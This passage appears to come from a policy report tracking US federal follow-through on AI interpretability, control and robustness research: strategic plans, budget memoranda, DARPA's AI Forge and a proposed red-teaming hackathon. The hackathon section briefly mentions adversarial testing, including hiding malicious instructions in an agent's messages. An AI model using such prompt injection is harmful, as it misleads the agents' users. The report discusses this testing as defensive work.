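The plan has no budget of its own. The Center for Data Innovation's *Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI* (2019) described it as guidance for the agencies that fund research. Its influence therefore depends on people who already control money. Suppose an NSF program officer has $10 million left and could spend it on either interpretability or better robots. If OSTP puts interpretability near the top of the plan, she can cite that when her director asks about her choice. But if OSTP includes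 both without ranking them, the plan doesn't help her choose.

OSTP published the latest edition on 23 May 2023, under President Biden. It was the first update since 2019, according to the law firm Akin's notice, *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2023). One of its nine strategies is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, which includes protecting them from attack, so robustness had a clear place. Neither interpretability nor control had its own strategy, and OSTP treated explanation mainly as one of several things that make a system trustworthy. If OSTP followed the Action Plan and gave all three areas priority, interpretability and control would gain the most.

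### The missing edition

OSTP began work on replacing the 2023 edition of the research strategy before the Action Plan came out. From 29 April to 29 May 2025, it took comments on how to rewrite the strategy to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader in AI". The new plan would cover the next three to five years. NITRD's web page for the responses, *90 FR 17835* (2025), is dated 11 June.

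The comment period closed eight weeks before the White House published the Action Plan, so commenters couldn't respond to its passage on interpretability. They also wrote before DARPA and the frontier companies drew up AI Forge's research problems. If OSTP published the new edition at the end of 2026, the comments behind it would be about a year and a half old.

In its January 2026 briefing paper, the House Science Committee mentioned only the request for comments as progress on this recommendation. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires an update to the strategy at least every three years. The last edition came out in May 2023, so OSTP should have finished the next by May 2026, but none appears to have come out by late November. OSTP may have a draft that only other agencies have seen. Meanwhile, agencies have little reason to follow the 2023 edition, because OSTP has said it will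 rewrite the strategy.

### The priorities memoranda

OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also send agencies a joint annual memorandum on research priorities, which is more closely tied to spending than the strategic plan. Earlier administrations usually sent it in August, when agencies are preparing their budget proposals for the following fiscal year, according to *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (2025) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. OMB later reviews those proposals, so an agency that ignores the memorandum has to defend its choice to an office that helped write it. But Congress can still fund other priorities.

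The memorandum for fiscal 2027 came out on 23 September 2025, two months after the Action Plan. AI was the first subject under the first of five priorities. For fundamental AI research, the White House (2025) named four areas of emphasis:

- new AI architectures;
- techniques that need less data or perform better;
- the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems;
- adversarial robustness, resilience and security.

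The Action Plan's three research areas thus took up half the list. The White House separately prioritized better ways of measuring whether AI systems are reliable, accurate and robust. The Action Plan had recommended this kind of prominence for the strategic plan. But the White House didn't rank the four areas or set funding amounts for them, so an agency could follow the guidance by spending its whole AI budget on new architectures.

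The 14-page memorandum for fiscal 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), by contrast, does not mention AI interpretability, AI control or adversarial robustness. It uses "control" for things like guiding spacecraft and running automated experiments. AI is still prominent, but mostly as a tool for other sciences, through the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. Kratsios and Vought, who direct OSTP and OMB, write that the mission was designed to avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant".

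The omission doesn't prove that the White House lost interest, since it had announced AI Forge seven weeks earlier and may have considered the subject dealt with. According to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026), the memorandum was also an annex to *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report on renewing American research. That helps to explain the emphasis on AI as a scientific instrument.

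The timing is still awkward for AI Forge, because DARPA may need money for later rounds of projects when fiscal 2028 begins in October 2027. An official defending that money can no longer cite a line about interpretability in the latest memorandum, but could cite its general support for foundational computer science or its advice to fund "pre-competitive" AI work that industry is unlikely to do alone. A sceptical colleague could answer that Anthropic already pays for interpretability research, so this is one of the subfields the government should avoid crowding.

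Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to take the priorities into account "as appropriate", which gives agencies considerable discretion. They set a firm deadline only for a different part of the memorandum. Agencies with research budgets of at least $3 billion had 90 days, until 19 October 2026, to submit plans for changing how they fund science, such as by using more prizes and faster grants. The plans didn't have to cover any particular subject.

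Among other changes, Kratsios and Vought want more grants that last five years or longer, with all the money set aside in the first year. These would suit interpretability research well because they would give a team time for the theoretical work that doesn't fit into AI Forge's 12 months.

### Two entries in a list of 87

The three research areas reappeared less than four weeks after the fiscal 2028 memorandum, when the White House released its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) on 17 August 2026. Congress requires this strategy after each new National Security Strategy. An appendix contains an updated list of 14 critical technology areas, including AI and autonomy, whose 12 subfields include "Interpretability and control" and "Adversarial robustness and AI security".

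The full list has 87 subfields, including crewed spaceflight and high-entropy alloys. The White House wants agencies to keep a "dedicated focus" on American leadership in each of the 14 areas, but lists the subfields only as examples. The Defense Department could therefore claim to have covered AI and autonomy by working on robots and drone swarms, without doing any interpretability research.

The strategy still gives DARPA a more useful argument than the memorandum does. The White House says the government should bear more of the cost where a security need is critical and companies have less incentive to invest, which is close to DARPA's case for AI Forge. The White House also describes the two documents as complementary, with the memorandum setting budget priorities and the strategy guiding how agencies organise research for national security. That may help DARPA more than NSF, most of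 whose work has no direct military purpose.

OSTP and the National Security Council are supposed to coordinate more detailed plans for the technologies on the list, but the White House set no deadline. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan (2026) pointed out on 20 August that OSTP had still not produced an AI plan that was due. OSTP could combine the detailed plan for AI with the overdue R&D strategy, since both would guide federal AI research. However, a plan written mainly for national security might leave out civilian uses such as medicine.

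### The hackathon

As of late November 2026, no public event appears to match the White House's proposal for a hackathon in which five federal bodies would have academics test AI systems, so there are no public results to assess. The White House's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, has menu entries for education and a Presidential AI Challenge but none for a hackathon. The armed forces hold their own hackathons, and a closed one could have included this kind of testing without public notice.

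Several public events sound similar to the White House's hackathon but have different aims. The Presidential AI Challenge, which Trump ordered three months before the Action Plan came out, highlights the achievements of students and teachers. ACT-IAC, a group that brings together government and the technology industry, runs an *AI Hackathon* that gives teams 14 days to build AI tools for federal agencies. A team there might build a chatbot that answers questions about veterans' benefits, while a team at the White House's hackathon would try to make the chatbot give wrong answers.

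The two hackathons in DARPA's CLARA program come somewhat closer, but they test the contractors' own research prototypes, and the evaluators work for the program. CAISI tests commercial models. The Wilson Center notes that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute recently published a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. CAISI's testing provides some of the information the White House wanted, but it doesn't involve outside academics, who might find faults that government testers miss.

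The best precedent is from the Biden administration, which announced in May 2023 that hackers would probe commercial language models at the DEF CON security conference. Business2Community reported that the organisers expected thousands of participants, who would test models such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard partly against the administration's principles for AI. The conference took place in August, about three months after the announcement, whereas the Trump administration has had more than a year to organise something similar.

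A hackathon can find faults that a single group of testers would miss. Suppose each team has a 10 per cent chance of finding that the supply agent treats every road closure as permanent. If 20 teams work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). With 50 teams, it falls to about half of 1 per cent. The benefit is smaller if the teams all download the same attack software, because they will tend to miss the same faults. Inviting teams from different subjects would help. A logistics student might test the agent with an expired curfew because she knows that real closures end, whereas a computer scientist might focus on hiding malicious instructions in the agent's messages.

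### Did naming a lead agency help?

AI Forge probably got further than the hackathon because the White House made DARPA responsible for the program, so DARPA would have to answer for a failure to start it. The hackathon has five coordinators, and each can wait for the others to act. Whichever goes first may have to find the venue, persuade companies to lend their models and pay most of the bill.

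The Wilson Center's audit gives this explanation some support. It found the plan's record weaker where success depends on sustained coordination between agencies. But other recommendations in the plan fit the explanation less well:

| Recommendation | Who was to act | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness program | DARPA leads, with CAISI and NSF | AI Forge, announced in June 2026 |
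| New AI R&D Strategic Plan | OSTP leads | Request for comments, but no new edition |
| Centre for sharing information on AI security threats | Homeland Security leads | White House still presented it as a proposal in August 2026 |
| Way for DNA manufacturers to share warnings about suspicious customers | OSTP convenes | Wilson Center found none |
| Automated cloud laboratories | NSF, Energy Department and NIST, with no lead | $400 million NSF network |
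| Financial market for computing power | NIST, OSTP and NSF, with no lead | Wilson Center found no federal market |
| AI hackathon | Five federal bodies, with no lead | No public event found |

Of the four recommendations with a lead or convening agency, only AI Forge has produced a funded program. The cloud laboratories, one of the three recommendations without such an agency, have also produced one. Seven cases are too few to measure the effect of naming a lead, but they show that a recommendation with a lead may not produce a funded program and that one without a lead sometimes does.

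It may matter more whether an agency can do the work with its own money and ordinary methods. DARPA regularly starts research programs, and NSF has long paid for laboratories. But a market for computing power needs buyers and sellers, and DNA manufacturers have to be willing to share information about their customers. No agency can create either just by issuing a call for proposals. The hackathon falls in between because NSF or the Defense Department could pay for one but would probably need companies to provide some of the models.

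The strategic plan doesn't fit this explanation either, because writing strategies is part of OSTP's ordinary work. OSTP had a lead role, a set of public comments and a legal duty to update the plan. Other agencies may have disagreed about the contents, but in the 16 months after the Action Plan OSTP still issued two priorities memoranda, a long report on American science and a national security research strategy. The most likely reason for the missing edition is that OSTP put other documents first.
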